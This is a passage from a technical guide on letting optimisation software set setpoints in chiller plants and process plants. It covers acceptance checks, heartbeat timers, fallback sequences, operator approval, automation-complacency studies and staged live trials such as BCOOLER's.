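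A server first confirms the outside application's identity and then tests its request against true-or-false rules, which the plant owner is responsible for writing. The application has no information about the plant's layout, so a mapping step translates the request into a change to one valve. The acceptance step checks that the plant is ready, including whether any staff needed for the action are present. Mapping verification checks whether the change makes sense at that moment. In the demonstration, the valve stays open despite a request to close it if the water is already below the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum levels. A range test could not have stopped that request, because "closed" is always a valid position for a valve.

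If a request involves several changes, the plant makes all of them or none. It stores each request and reply with a timestamp. The sender gets feedback on the request's progress but no details of the plant's internal design. This protects the owner's know-how, but an optimiser that receives only a failure notice may send the same request again every five minutes. When the owner runs the optimiser, the reply should include the reason for the failure and the value still in force.

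NE 194 suits software that supplies setpoints continuously, such as model predictive control. NAMUR describes an interface with a defined procedure for switching the software on and off, rules for its write access, and a watchdog that monitors whether the software is available. The interface checks values against adjustable limits, gradients and freeze times. The gradient check is the rate test that the 46 °F command failed, and the freeze-time check presumably flags a value that has stayed the same for too long.

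The recommendation also covers partial operation, when the software controls only some of its usual setpoints. In a distillation column, if an operator takes back the target for the top product while the optimiser keeps adjusting the target for the bottom product, each will disturb the other's end of the column. When the two ends interact strongly, as in Rosenthal's simulated column, it is safer to hand back both targets together.

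### Heartbeats and smooth transfer

A heartbeat timer takes control away from the optimiser when the optimiser's messages stop. Each set of commands includes a counter that goes up by one, and the plant control system restarts the timer whenever a new number arrives. If the timer runs out, the control system clears the optimiser's setpoints and the fallback sequence takes over. The timer should run on site so it still works when the network fails.

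Some industrial controllers have such a timer built in. A post on the user forum for Emerson's DeltaV control system, *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, describes a controller that leaves its remote-setpoint mode if the outside value does not change within a set time. The *Parameter description* in a manual for valve equipment includes a setting for what the device does next. A timer that requires the value to change could expire needlessly, because an optimiser may correctly send 44 °F for two hours. The timer can check a counter instead. The counter should increase only after a new calculation, because a separate heartbeat program can keep running long after the optimiser has frozen.

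The time limit depends on how long an old setpoint remains safe. If an old setpoint could do harm after 30 minutes and a correction takes 15 minutes to work, the timer must run out within 15 minutes. With commands every five minutes, a 12-minute limit allows for one missed command and a delay of up to two minutes in the next. A six-minute limit would trigger the fallback whenever a command was more than a minute late.

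When the timer runs out, the plant can hold the last setpoint, move to a fixed one, or start the fallback sequence. *UFC 3-430-11*, a set of US design criteria, similarly calls for a failed controller to hand over to its backup and send an alarm. If there is no backup, the controller should switch to manual, hold its last output and send the alarm. Holding a setpoint is acceptable only if that value would be safe until somebody responds, which could take a whole weekend at an unstaffed site.

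The same criteria call for "bumpless" transfer between automatic and manual control, in which the output does not jump at the switch. For a setpoint, the incoming controller starts from the current value and moves gradually to its own. If the current setpoint is 45 °F and the fallback sequence's is 42 °F, a ramp of half a degree every five minutes takes half an hour. That is too slow if the handover happened because the building was too warm, so the ramp should be faster in the direction that removes the danger.

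A controller on standby can also cause a jump through its integral term, which adds up past errors to correct a persistent one. Suppose the fallback sequence includes a loop aiming for 42 °F while the optimiser holds the water at 45 °F. After six hours, the loop has accumulated 18 degree-hours of error that it could not correct, and it may drive the plant to full cooling when it takes over. To prevent this, engineers make the standby loop follow the plant's actual output until the switch. The optimiser must do the same before it resumes control, or it will repeat the 46 °F mistake.

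### How BCOOLER handed control back

At BCOOLER's sites, the conventional control sequence ran the plant until an operator flipped a switch that let BCOOLER's commands through. The plant fell back to that sequence automatically if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if a software bug or conflicting constraints kept it from producing an action. The development team or Trane, the building-system provider, could also disable BCOOLER if they were uncomfortable with its commands. Trane then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

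The fallback rule needs a tolerance because, when an optimiser runs close to a 45 °F limit, sensor noise alone will sometimes push the reading a tenth of a degree past it. If every crossing caused a handover, the plant might change controllers many times a day. A rule such as "above 46 °F for ten minutes" prevents that, but 46 °F then becomes the limit the owner actually enforces, so it has to be safe too.

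A manual restart is also a good rule after automatic handovers, so that someone finds the cause first. Otherwise, the optimiser can push the water over the limit, lose control to the fallback sequence, regain it once the water has cooled, and repeat the cycle. Luo and colleagues discovered some data faults only by monitoring BCOOLER closely or by noticing that the plant had taken control back from it, so the log should record the reason for every handover.

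### When the fallback sequence is unsafe

An optimiser can leave a plant in conditions very different from those the fallback sequence created when it ran the plant itself. The sequence's years of use therefore don't show that it can take over safely from the optimiser, although people tend to treat it as safe for that reason.

The clinic described earlier has cooling coils that don't work adequately with water above 47 °F. Suppose the optimiser stopped one chiller 70 minutes ago and the afternoon has since turned hot. The building now needs 100 tons more cooling, about 350 kW, than the remaining chillers can supply. If the chilled-water loop holds 100 cubic metres, the water warms by about 5.4 °F an hour. (All the figures are invented, and the calculation ignores that warmer water absorbs less heat from the building.) The fallback sequence takes over and tries to restart the stopped chiller,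 but the two-hour rule keeps it off for another 50 minutes.

| Water temperature at handover | Time until it reaches 47 °F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 42 °F | 55 minutes | The chiller restarts just in time |
| 45 °F | 22 minutes | The clinic's water is too warm for about half an hour |

The fallback sequence, the load and the equipment are the same in both rows. The optimiser had used up the reserve of cold water that the sequence needed. In a BACnet building, an operator might not be able to restart the machine early either, since a minimum off time at priority level 6 outranks a manual command at level 8. The owner should decide in advance whether one early restart is worth the wear on the machine, and who may authorise it.

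A better solution is to prevent the optimiser from putting the plant in a state from which the fallback sequence can't recover. Before stopping a chiller or raising the water temperature, the optimiser can simulate an immediate handover to the fallback sequence and reject the command if the simulated plant crosses a limit. A simpler version bans having a recently stopped chiller and water above, say, 43 °F at the same time. This uses some extra energy, but the fallback sequence offers little protection if it works only on mild days.

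Switching to the fallback also doesn't fix some faults. If the plant drops the optimiser because a thermometer has failed, and the fallback sequence uses the same thermometer, it will act on the same bad readings. If the cause is a lack of chiller capacity, the shortage will remain under either controller. In a chemical plant, the fallback may restore purity targets that operators chose for a different feed.

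A fallback sequence can also become outdated while nobody uses it. During BCOOLER's trials, the two controllers alternated from day to day, so the conventional one ran regularly and any fault in it would have shown up quickly. After a trial ends, months may pass between handovers while contractors replace pumps and move sensors. The trials also provide little evidence about the handovers, because the team excluded the first two hours after each one from its analysis to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results.

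### Layers that fail together

One fault can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Having four safeguards (the optimiser's filter, the acceptance check, the violation monitor and the fallback sequence) therefore doesn't mean that four things must go wrong before anyone is harmed.

If two checks each miss 2% of dangerous setpoints and fail independently, both miss the same one 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time, or once in 2,500. If instead a tenth of each check's misses come from a fault in a thermometer they share, that fault alone makes both checks miss 0.002 of the time. Adding the independent misses, 0.018 × 0.018, brings the total to 0.0023, or about once in 430, which is nearly six times as often. A third check on the same thermometer would improve this only to about once in 500. Moving one of the existing checks to a different thermometer would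 help far more.

BCOOLER shows how easily this can happen on a live plant. A chiller's thermometer and the one in the main supply pipe differed by 2 °F, so the software learned to send a setpoint of 47 °F to get a main-pipe reading of 45 °F, which was the limit. Luo and colleagues treat this as a useful correction, which it was if the main thermometer was right. If that thermometer was reading 2 °F low, the water was at 47 °F, and neither the optimiser nor the check on its limit would have detected the error. An alarm set to go off when the two thermometers differed by more than 1 °F would at least have prompted someone to check them against a third.

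The acceptance check and the optimiser may also share a configuration file, which is less obvious. BCOOLER had one for each site, defining the sensors, setpoints, objective and all the constraints. If both read their limits from the same file and somebody types 54 instead of 45, both will allow 54 °F. A second person should enter the plant's limits separately, from the approved list. Software can then compare the two versions and report differences, but it should not copy one over the other. The acceptance check also needs retesting after changes such as those made during BCOOLER's live experiment, when the team several times changed the program that turned its commands into equipment commands.

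A network failure can stop the optimiser's commands, the alarm to the duty engineer and the remote override at the same time. The heartbeat timer, the fallback sequence and at least one off switch should therefore work with the network cable unplugged. The acceptance check and the fallback sequence often run in the same controller. If that controller crashes, both stop, leaving only the interlocks and cut-outs.

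On a hazardous process, the safety instrumented system has to work when all of these have failed, so it must have its own sensors, logic and valves, which the optimiser cannot operate or alter. The optimiser may read the safety system's measurements through a one-way connection. If it could also change a trip point, an error in its model could raise both the reactor's pressure setpoint and the pressure at which the trip acts, and the trip would then act too late to protect the reactor. This separation also limits what an attacker could do through the optimiser.

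A password or software permission is weak separation, because someone can change it during maintenance and forget to change it back. Engineers should test the separation on a test system or during a shutdown by trying to write to a trip setting from the optimiser's account. They should repeat the test after every upgrade.

They should also look for indirect ways the optimiser could disable a trip. Some plants automatically bypass certain trips during start-up, such as a low-flow trip that would otherwise prevent a pump from starting. If the optimiser can put the plant into start-up mode, it can disable that trip without writing to the safety system, so the mode command has to be removed from its list of setpoints.

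## Dividing decisions between operators and the optimiser

The acceptance check, the heartbeat timer and the interlocks work whether or not anybody is watching the plant. The owner still has to decide which setpoints a person should see before they take effect. The choices range from recommended setpoints that an operator enters by hand to closed-loop operation with an off switch.

| Arrangement | What the operator does | What the operator can catch | What tends to get through |
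|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Reads each recommendation and enters the setpoint | Values that conflict with maintenance, plans or experience | Plausible wrong values, and typing errors |
| Approval of each change | Accepts or refuses, and the software enters the value | The same conflicts | Plausible wrong values, especially once approval becomes a habit |
| Approval of exceptions | Decides only on unusual changes, such as stopping a chiller | Large or unfamiliar changes | A run of small changes |
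| Closed loop with override | Watches the plant and takes over if something looks wrong | Problems that show in the measurements before they do harm | Fast harm, and wrong setpoints that look normal |

The owner has to define carefully what counts as an exception. In the earlier example, an optimiser warmed the chilled water from 42 to 46 °F in half-degree steps. If only steps larger than 1 °F need approval, none of these steps goes to the operator. If the 1 °F limit applies to the total change since the last value a person approved, the optimiser needs approval at 43.5 °F, after 15 minutes. If nobody responds to the request, keeping the old setpoint is usually the right default.

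### Google's move from advice to control

Google began by using neural networks to recommend cooling settings at a live data centre, as Evans and Gao (2016) describe in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended actions stayed within limits. With the recommendations switched on, the site used 40% less energy for cooling. Evans and Gao illustrate this with one typical day of testing and do not report how many recommendations were refused.

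By 2018, Google was letting the software apply its own setpoints. According to Gamble and Gao, the idea came from the operators. They had learned from the software's recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more machines. But carrying out the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision", so they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand.

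An optimiser on a five-minute cycle makes 288 recommendations a day. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 9.6 hours a day. This would take up 40% of one person's time on every shift and leave that person no more than three minutes in a row for anything else. Two minutes is also a short review, since it would allow only ten seconds for each of BCOOLER's twelve commands.

A chiller plant optimiser on a five-minute cycle recommends 288 changes a day, and an operator who spent two minutes reviewing each would need 9.6 hours. Approval of each change is therefore realistic only as a short trial. If only 5% of the changes need approval, the operator gets about 14 a day and can spend ten minutes on each in a quarter of that time. Less frequent recommendations also make review manageable. Reviewing one an hour, at two minutes each, takes 48 minutes a day, which is reasonable for a distillation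 column whose feed changes every few hours.

### How well people check advice

Even with enough time, people often fail to notice that advice is wrong. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system. When something failed, they had to identify the fault, order the repair and control the affected part by hand in the meantime. One group of 14 worked without help. Software diagnosed the fault for the second group, also listed what to do for the third, and for the fourth also carried out the actions once the student agreed. In the main test, the software made 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

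Of the 42 students with software, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the team had warned them to check. Only one of the 14 students working alone got that fault wrong. The share who accepted the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36% to 50% across the three kinds of software, but the groups were too small for this to be a clear difference. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that people check advice better when they have to carry it out themselves.

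Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to recognise that the diagnosis was wrong. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. A log showing that an operator opened the right screens before approving a setpoint is therefore weak evidence that the operator really checked it.

The software helped overall. Students using it diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those working alone. Including the last fault, which the software misdiagnosed, the scores were about 98% and 91%. But if the operator's job is to catch the optimiser's mistakes, only the last fault matters. More than 4 in 10 of the students using the software failed on it, compared with the 1 in 10 failure rate that HSE usually assumes.

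They were students, and working operators know their plants far better. But operators also see a much longer run of good advice. An optimiser on a five-minute cycle sends about 52,000 sets of setpoints in six months. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) links over-reliance to long periods in which automation works properly before its first failure. Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies that found complacency, or monitoring too little, in experts as well as novices.

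Manzey and colleagues cite two similar earlier experiments in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. In another experiment, pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. By contrast, one study found that when software acted unless the operator vetoed it, people spent longer checking and coped better after it failed. But they were also under different time pressure, so the result is hard to interpret.

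There is less evidence on lost skill. After two hours with the software, all of Manzey's students went back to manual work. Those whose software had carried out the actions kept the oxygen level in range slightly less well than at the start, while the other software groups had improved. Their diagnoses were no less accurate. The effect is small, but two hours is also very short compared with the months an operator may spend watching an optimiser.

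Recent work with AI advice is more encouraging for simple faults. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz et al., 2025), 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had AI support that detected faults early, explained the consequences and listed recovery steps. In two simpler faults, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same alarm system and on-screen procedures but no AI.

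The hardest fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator was assumed to repair the cooling. The AI made no significant difference to how many failed here, though the groups of 21 could have been too small to show a modest benefit. A group with prioritised alarms failed less often than a group without them, and held the reactor temperature for longer. An owner with a limited budget should probably improve the alarms before buying an AI adviser.

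Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 people on the same simulator. Those with AI support had a lower workload and looked at the AI's advice more than at the procedure. The detailed results show that they were less aware of the situation, but the abstract says they were more aware, so the experiment provides little evidence either way.

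### Why operators refuse advice and switch controllers off

On working plants, engineers complain more often that operators use the software too little than too much. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe learned policies that choose setpoints in automotive polymer plants. The team chooses between competing policies using a score that gives half its weight to a penalty for departing from the setpoints operators used. When the team removed the penalty at one plant for six months, operators overrode 23% of the policies, although all had passed the tests of accuracy and process stability.

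That figure covers only 15 policies, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number (three policies would be 20% and four would be 27%). It also comes from the company's own dashboards. The penalty is an interesting idea. Operators will resist a policy less if it stays close to what they already do, but such a policy also has less room to improve the plant. A low override rate may mean only that the software imitates its operators well, including their mistakes.

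Older and larger figures exist for advanced process control, which in practice mostly means model predictive control. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites a survey in which these controllers were in use 86% of the time, and another of ethylene plants that found 77%. The article also estimates that 25% of applications fail within months and another 40% within about three years, mostly for lack of support and monitoring. It leads up to a case study of monitoring software, so its authors had a reason to stress the problem. Control Global similarly estimates that about 65% of controllers are turned off in their second and third years where nobody maintains the models regularly. None of these figures measures refusals alone, because controllers also stop for maintenance and technical faults.

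Boder's *Switching off* draws on a control engineer's experience to explain why operators switch controllers off. The controller may lack a limit that matters to the operators, or its model may no longer match the process. A new operator may have missed the training. If a controller runs a whole unit, operators tend to switch the whole controller off when one part performs badly. Some operators prefer to run the plant themselves. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) adds that operators sometimes return to old habits after a few months, and that people sometimes blame the controller unfairly for an incident.

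Operators can also disable an optimiser without switching it off. Boder describes an oil refinery where operators had gradually narrowed the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser could change very little. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. In *Making APC Work*, Dhaliwal warns that hours in service are a poor measure of success, because a controller can be on and deliver very little. He often finds that the engineers responsible for these controllers spend only 15–20% of their time on them.

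Recording operators' refusals is useful because some reveal a fault in the optimiser. If operators on three different shifts reject the same recommendation to stop a pump, they may all know of a constraint that is missing from the optimiser's list.

### Does a person in the loop make the plant safe?

Having a person approve each command makes an optimiser safer only if that person can recognise a bad setpoint and correct it before it does harm.

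In the clinic example, the water took 22 minutes to warm from 45 °F to its 47 °F limit. If a correction needs 15 minutes to take effect, the operator has seven minutes to notice the problem, understand it and act. Someone at the screen with nothing else to do could manage that, but a duty engineer who has to drive to the site could not. If harm occurs within two minutes, as it might when a reactor overheats, only an automatic device can prevent it.

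The operator also needs information that doesn't come through the optimiser. If both rely on the same faulty thermometer, the operator's approval won't catch the error, however carefully they read the screen. Showing a second thermometer's reading on the same screen gives the operator a chance to notice the fault.

During an alarm flood, the plant is most likely to need a correction and the operator has the least attention to spare. The 18-minute experiment suggests that adding advice to the screen won't solve this. When many alarms are active, the optimiser should stop sending approval requests and either hold its setpoints or hand over to the fallback sequence, whichever the owner has found safe in that situation.

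Operators must also be free to refuse the optimiser's commands. According to Boder, operators on most sites have the final say over advanced controls. Managers can unintentionally weaken that authority if they judge a shift by the optimiser's hours in service, because every refusal then makes the shift look worse. If a building setpoint has no priority slots, the optimiser's next command also overrides the operator's refusal.

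The best argument for keeping operators involved is that they know things no sensor records. They may know that a fitter will open up a pump at ten o'clock, a bearing has begun to whine, the air near a motor smells of hot insulation, or 300 people are coming to a conference tomorrow. Oil & Gas Journal calls well-trained operators invaluable for spotting trouble early. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a plant operator who leaves a pump in place despite an AI alert to replace it, because she has a spare ready and wants to see whether the prediction is right. She could also raise the alert's threshold or look at earlier cases in which the pump failed.

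This is a strong argument for employing operators but a weaker one for making them approve every setpoint. An operator who hears a noisy bearing at ten in the morning needs a quick way to take that pump out of the optimiser's choices. It would not help to have approved the 120 sets of setpoints since midnight. The knowledge is also lost if nobody is on site, since a remote operator can't smell a hot motor. The pilots in the icing experiment had the physical evidence but still followed the wrong advice.

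In most plants, it makes sense for the optimiser to run in closed loop within narrow limits and for operators to approve changes that are large, unfamiliar or hard to reverse. Operators should be able to add a restriction at any time. An initial period in which the optimiser only gives advice is useful because operators can find missing constraints before it has control. If harm can occur faster than a person can respond, the owner should not count operator approval as protection.

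### What operators need

The display should show who controls each setpoint, the value in force, the time of the last new command and the limits currently constraining the optimiser. When a proposal needs approval, the display should give the operator enough information to challenge it. For a proposal to stop a chiller, it might show the following (with invented figures):

| Item | What the operator sees |
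|---|---|
| Proposal | Stop chiller 3, which has run for five hours |
| Reason | The other two chillers can carry the present load |
| Prediction | Supply water reaches 44.6 °F within two hours; the limit is 45.5 °F |
| Assumption | The load does not rise by more than 10% |
| Second reading | The two supply thermometers agree within 0.3 °F |
| If this is wrong | Chiller 3 cannot restart for two hours |
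| If nobody answers | Chiller 3 keeps running |

The operator can check the load assumption against the building's plans for the afternoon. It may be better to ask for the operator's own forecast before showing the proposal. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, advice reduced the harm from time pressure only when it came after people had made their own assessment, and people and software together mostly did worse than the software alone. Asking first takes longer, so it suits a dozen exceptions a day but not 288 routine changes.

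Every operator on every shift needs training, including people who were on leave and those who only provide cover. Boder recommends sessions at the control panel and a day on a simulator. The simulator should sometimes give plausible but wrong recommendations, because practice with other failures may not teach operators to reject them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training. These participants later overlooked fewer faults when the alarm did not sound, but were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

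Operators also need regular practice running the plant without the optimiser. One shift every three months in mild weather, plus a simulated hot afternoon, would be a reasonable start, though no experiment described here establishes the right interval. The owner can time how long each operator takes to bring the simulated plant back within its limits, and schedule more practice if the times get longer.

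The override rule should let any operator on duty take back one setpoint or switch off the whole optimiser, without first asking permission or proving a fault. The operator writes down the reason afterwards, and an engineer replies by the next working day. Operators should also be able to narrow a limit, provided the display lists the change with a name, a reason and a review date. The old limit should not return automatically on that date, because the narrower one may still be protecting something. A few sites lock the limits to prevent clamping, but then an operator with one local concern may have to switch off the optimiser.

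At shift handover, the outgoing operator should go through a short written list with the incoming one:

- which setpoints the optimiser controls, and which a person has taken back;
- which limits somebody has narrowed, and why;
- which sensors are doubtful and which machines are out of service or cannot restart yet;
- which recommendations the shift refused;
- what is due to happen next, such as maintenance, a change of feed or a large event.

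The last half hour of a shift is a bad time to approve a major change. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people in clinical work as least likely to catch a decision aid's errors when the aid has been generally reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending. If an optimiser recommends stopping a chiller at ten to six, the decision can usually wait for the operator who starts at six.

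## Testing on the live plant and measuring the results

An owner should hand control to an optimiser in stages, and decide in advance what the software must achieve before each stage begins. This is because people find it hard to move a project back a stage after months of work and promising energy results. The conditions below are suggestions for a chiller plant with a five-minute cycle, not requirements from a standard.

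| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Engineers check a year of logs and the live readings | Every sensor used in a limit has the right unit and a recent calibration, and every setpoint has moved enough to show its effect |
| Simulation | The optimiser runs a model of the plant, including faults | It breaks no action constraint and recovers safely from every fault on the list |
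| Shadow mode | The optimiser calculates setpoints from live data, and the plant ignores them | For four weeks, every command would have passed the acceptance check, and prediction errors stayed within the safety margin |
| Advisory mode | Operators enter the setpoints they accept | Engineers have answered every refusal, and the plant responds to the accepted setpoints as predicted |
| Closed loop, narrow band | The optimiser writes two or three setpoints, close to their usual values | For eight weeks, including some hot days, it broke limits no more often than the old rules did, and every shift has rehearsed the fallback |
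| Wider authority | The optimiser gets one more setpoint, or a wider band | It meets the closed-loop condition again after each change |

### From logged data to live control

The data audit comes first because every later stage relies on the same readings. At BCOOLER's first site, Luo and colleagues found gaps in the data, physically impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck on one reading. They recalculated some of the faulty measurements from others and left the rest out of the training data. Their checklist of these faults made the audit of the second site much quicker. A project can leave out a bad sensor unless a safety limit depends on it, in which case someone has to repair the sensor before the project continues.

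A good simulator is often missing at the next stage, as it was for BCOOLER, but a small physical rig can do part of the job. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a rig with 22 servers and one cooling unit, which they built because safety violations were unacceptable in the commercial data centre where they worked. They used it to compare their method with several others. Two of the learning methods used little energy but let the air reaching the servers go above the rig's 22 °C limit.

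Shadow mode tests the data feed, the timing and the constraints under real conditions, but it can't show what would have happened at setpoints the plant didn't use. If the plant is running at 44 °F and the optimiser proposes 46 °F, engineers can use the next hour's readings to check the model's prediction for 44 °F, but not for 46 °F. If a vendor reports from shadow mode that the software "would have saved 12%", the figure comes from the model that the owner is trying to test.

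Advisory mode is the first stage in which the plant responds to the optimiser's own choices. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes the longest example, a six-month review period at an ENEOS Materials distillation column in Japan. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to hold a steady liquid level while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The team trained the software on a simulator built from plant data. Engineers then examined its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain an action or see an energy benefit. During the six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed in the ones they accepted. The extra work was modest because they were already adjusting the valves that often. Although this software sets valves directly, the same sequence would suit a setpoint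 optimiser.

Zhan and colleagues chose their models by testing them on logged data and inspecting their outputs without applying them. The data-centre operator then let the software control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a server room, later 6, and eventually all 11.

A good result with the software controlling four units may not hold when it controls all eleven. If it cools too little with its four, the ordinary controllers on the other seven detect the warmer air and increase their cooling. Once the software controls all eleven, nothing in the room compensates for its mistakes. The owner should therefore treat the move to eleven units as a new test, with a short first run and someone watching.

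### Testing what the model has learned

BCOOLER retrained its networks every day, so an owner could not take each new model through six stages. An optimiser that retrains this often needs an automatic test that stops a bad model from being installed.

Prediction error, the obvious test, did not reveal that BCOOLER's early networks were ignoring the setpoints. Such a fault can add very little to the error. In an invented example, a model predicts a chiller plant's power with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 kW. The chilled-water setpoint was 44 °F for 98% of the logged year and 45 °F for the other 2%, when the plant used 6 kW less. A model that ignores the setpoint is wrong by a further 6 kW in that 2% of the data, which raises its typical error from 10.00 to 10.04 kW, a difference too small to notice.

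The sensitivity tests described earlier, which change one setpoint at a time in the model, do reveal it. In one of BCOOLER's tests, the team moved the chillers' 42 °F setpoint half a degree up and down and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected.

The expected changes must be worked out carefully, because a log mixes the effects of many causes. A plant runs more chillers on hot days, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of the weather to the second chiller. Luo and colleagues compared only hours with a similar wet-bulb temperature, a measure that combines heat and humidity and determines how well cooling towers work. Within that range, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of 200 tons, and less at 800 tons. A model that has learned how the plant behaves should predict that stopping the second chiller would save energy at 200 tons and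 increase energy use at 800 tons.

For the combined score, the team divided the error in each predicted change by a typical size for that effect, and then averaged over all the relationships. With invented figures and a simplified scale, two models might compare like this:

| Change to the setpoints | Expected (kW) | Model A (kW) | Model B (kW) | Score, A | Score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilled water 0.5 °F warmer | −3 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
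| Second chiller off, 200 tons | −40 | −30 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second chiller off, 800 tons | +25 | +30 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 0.21 | 1 |

Model B ignores the setpoints and scores 1, however well it predicts tomorrow's energy use.

An average score is convenient for ranking models but risky as the only pass criterion. If 29 tests score 0.1 and one scores 2 because the model predicts the effect in the wrong direction, the average is still only 0.16. Any relationship that a safety limit depends on should have its own pass mark.

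The team gave groups of predictions their own sub-networks with only the relevant inputs, so that the networks would use the setpoints. A prediction of water flow, for example, might need the flow setpoint and a few measurements near the pump. Luo and colleagues couldn't say how much each remedy helped, because every version would have had to run the plant through a range of weather. Research on data centres has a similar gap, as papers rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction with the energy it saves, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*.

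### Causing faults on purpose

The owner should deliberately create the likely faults, first in simulation and then, where safe, on the plant. On a live plant, engineers should corrupt only the optimiser's copy of a reading, so that the local controllers and cut-outs still receive the true value.

| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The optimiser freezes | Stop the calculation but leave its other programs running | The heartbeat timer runs out and the fallback sequence takes over |
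| The network fails | Unplug the cable | The same, with an alarm on site |
| A thermometer sticks | Send the optimiser a constant value | The software rejects the reading before the water can reach its limit |
| A thermometer reads low | Subtract 2 °F from the optimiser's copy | A comparison with a second thermometer raises an alarm |
| Limits conflict | Enter two limits that no value satisfies | The optimiser hands back control and names both limits |
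| A command gets lost | Block one write to the plant | The optimiser notices that the setpoint has not changed |

Connection faults are common enough to justify this effort. In the Indiana house where Mulayim and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with MPC, failures in the measuring system or the online link to the thermostat interrupted the learning controller five times. It lost about seven days in total, and each fault took between half a day and two days of work to fix.

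If a command is lost, the software can also wrongly learn that the setpoint has little effect, so Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the result for learning. They set a fixed minimum setpoint of 17 °C for both controllers that applied regardless of what their models predicted.

The fallback sequence needs its own rehearsals. The first should take place on a mild day at low load, when a failure would do little harm. Later ones should start from the operating states the optimiser usually selects, with warmer water and fewer chillers running, because these leave the least time to recover. The hottest case should be tested in simulation. A rehearsal passes if the water stays within its limit throughout and the operator on duty carries out the handover without help and with no vendor engineer standing by.

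### What the live trials found

BCOOLER's trials have the best design of those described here. At each site, the optimiser and Trane's conventional rules alternated daily for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once on every day of the week over a fortnight. Luo and colleagues grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the two controllers only within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group. The savings of 9% and 13% come from this comparison.

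The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. An optimiser has fewer choices when the plant runs near full capacity. The reported saving also grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the model had more data, the team had fixed some software faults, or autumn weather left more room to save. They took the variety of weather between seasons as a sign that the results would hold all year, but the trial lasted only three months, and the hottest weeks matter most for safety.

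The trial in the Indiana house shows how much a short test leaves uncertain. Mulayim and colleagues alternated MPC with ordinary thermostat settings during one winter, then ran the reinforcement learning controller two winters later. After discarding incomplete days, they had 65 days of ordinary operation, 23 of MPC and 23 of reinforcement learning. MPC saved 18.1% (95% confidence interval 4% to 31%) and reinforcement learning saved 20.9% (3% to 38%), so the trial can't show which controller saved more. It still added substantially to the evidence, since the team knew of only 43 days of earlier published tests of learning controllers in homes.

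Zhan and colleagues ran their software for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms, where it set fan speeds and valve positions directly. They report savings of 14–21% and no violations of the 25 °C limit on the air supplied to the servers. In their longest comparison, the software ran four units for two weeks, then the ordinary controllers ran the same units for two weeks. The software did better at every level of server load. Global Data Solutions, which employed four of the paper's authors, partly funded the work and supported the trials.

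The figures for the ENEOS column come from the companies involved. Yokogawa (2022) announced that the software had run the column for 35 consecutive days (840 hours). ENEOS formally adopted it a year later, after what Yokogawa called a successful field test. Control Global reported, in conference coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, that nobody had to take over during the 35 days and that every product met its specification. It also reported that the software kept controlling the column through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C, used about 40% less steam than manual control, and has now run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model. Four years of routine use is impressive if the account is right. The steam saving is harder to interpret because the comparison is with people adjusting valves by hand, and a well-designed conventional controller might have saved some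 of that steam too.

Power stations provide a larger industrial case, but with less detail. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes software trained to improve combustion in a coal-fired unit, using the unit's past operating data and a simulator learned from that data. Its developers report that the system is in use at four large power stations in China and that it improved combustion efficiency in real-world experiments. Coal quality and electrical output both affect combustion, so a fair test has to match them between the two controllers, as BCOOLER's test did with weather and load.

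| Site | Comparison | Time under AI | Reported saving | Limits and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chiller plants | Alternate days | About 45 days each | 9% and 13% | Violations about as frequent as under the old rules |
| House, MPC | Alternating periods, one winter | 23 days analysed | 18.1% | Acceptable comfort |
| House, reinforcement learning | Two winters later | 23 days analysed | 20.9% | Three reports of discomfort |
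| Two server rooms | Selected periods, and one fortnight after another | Over 2,000 hours | 14–21% | No violations reported |
| Distillation column (company claims) | Manual control | Over four years | About 40% of steam | No faulty product in the first 35 days |

### How a reported saving can mislead

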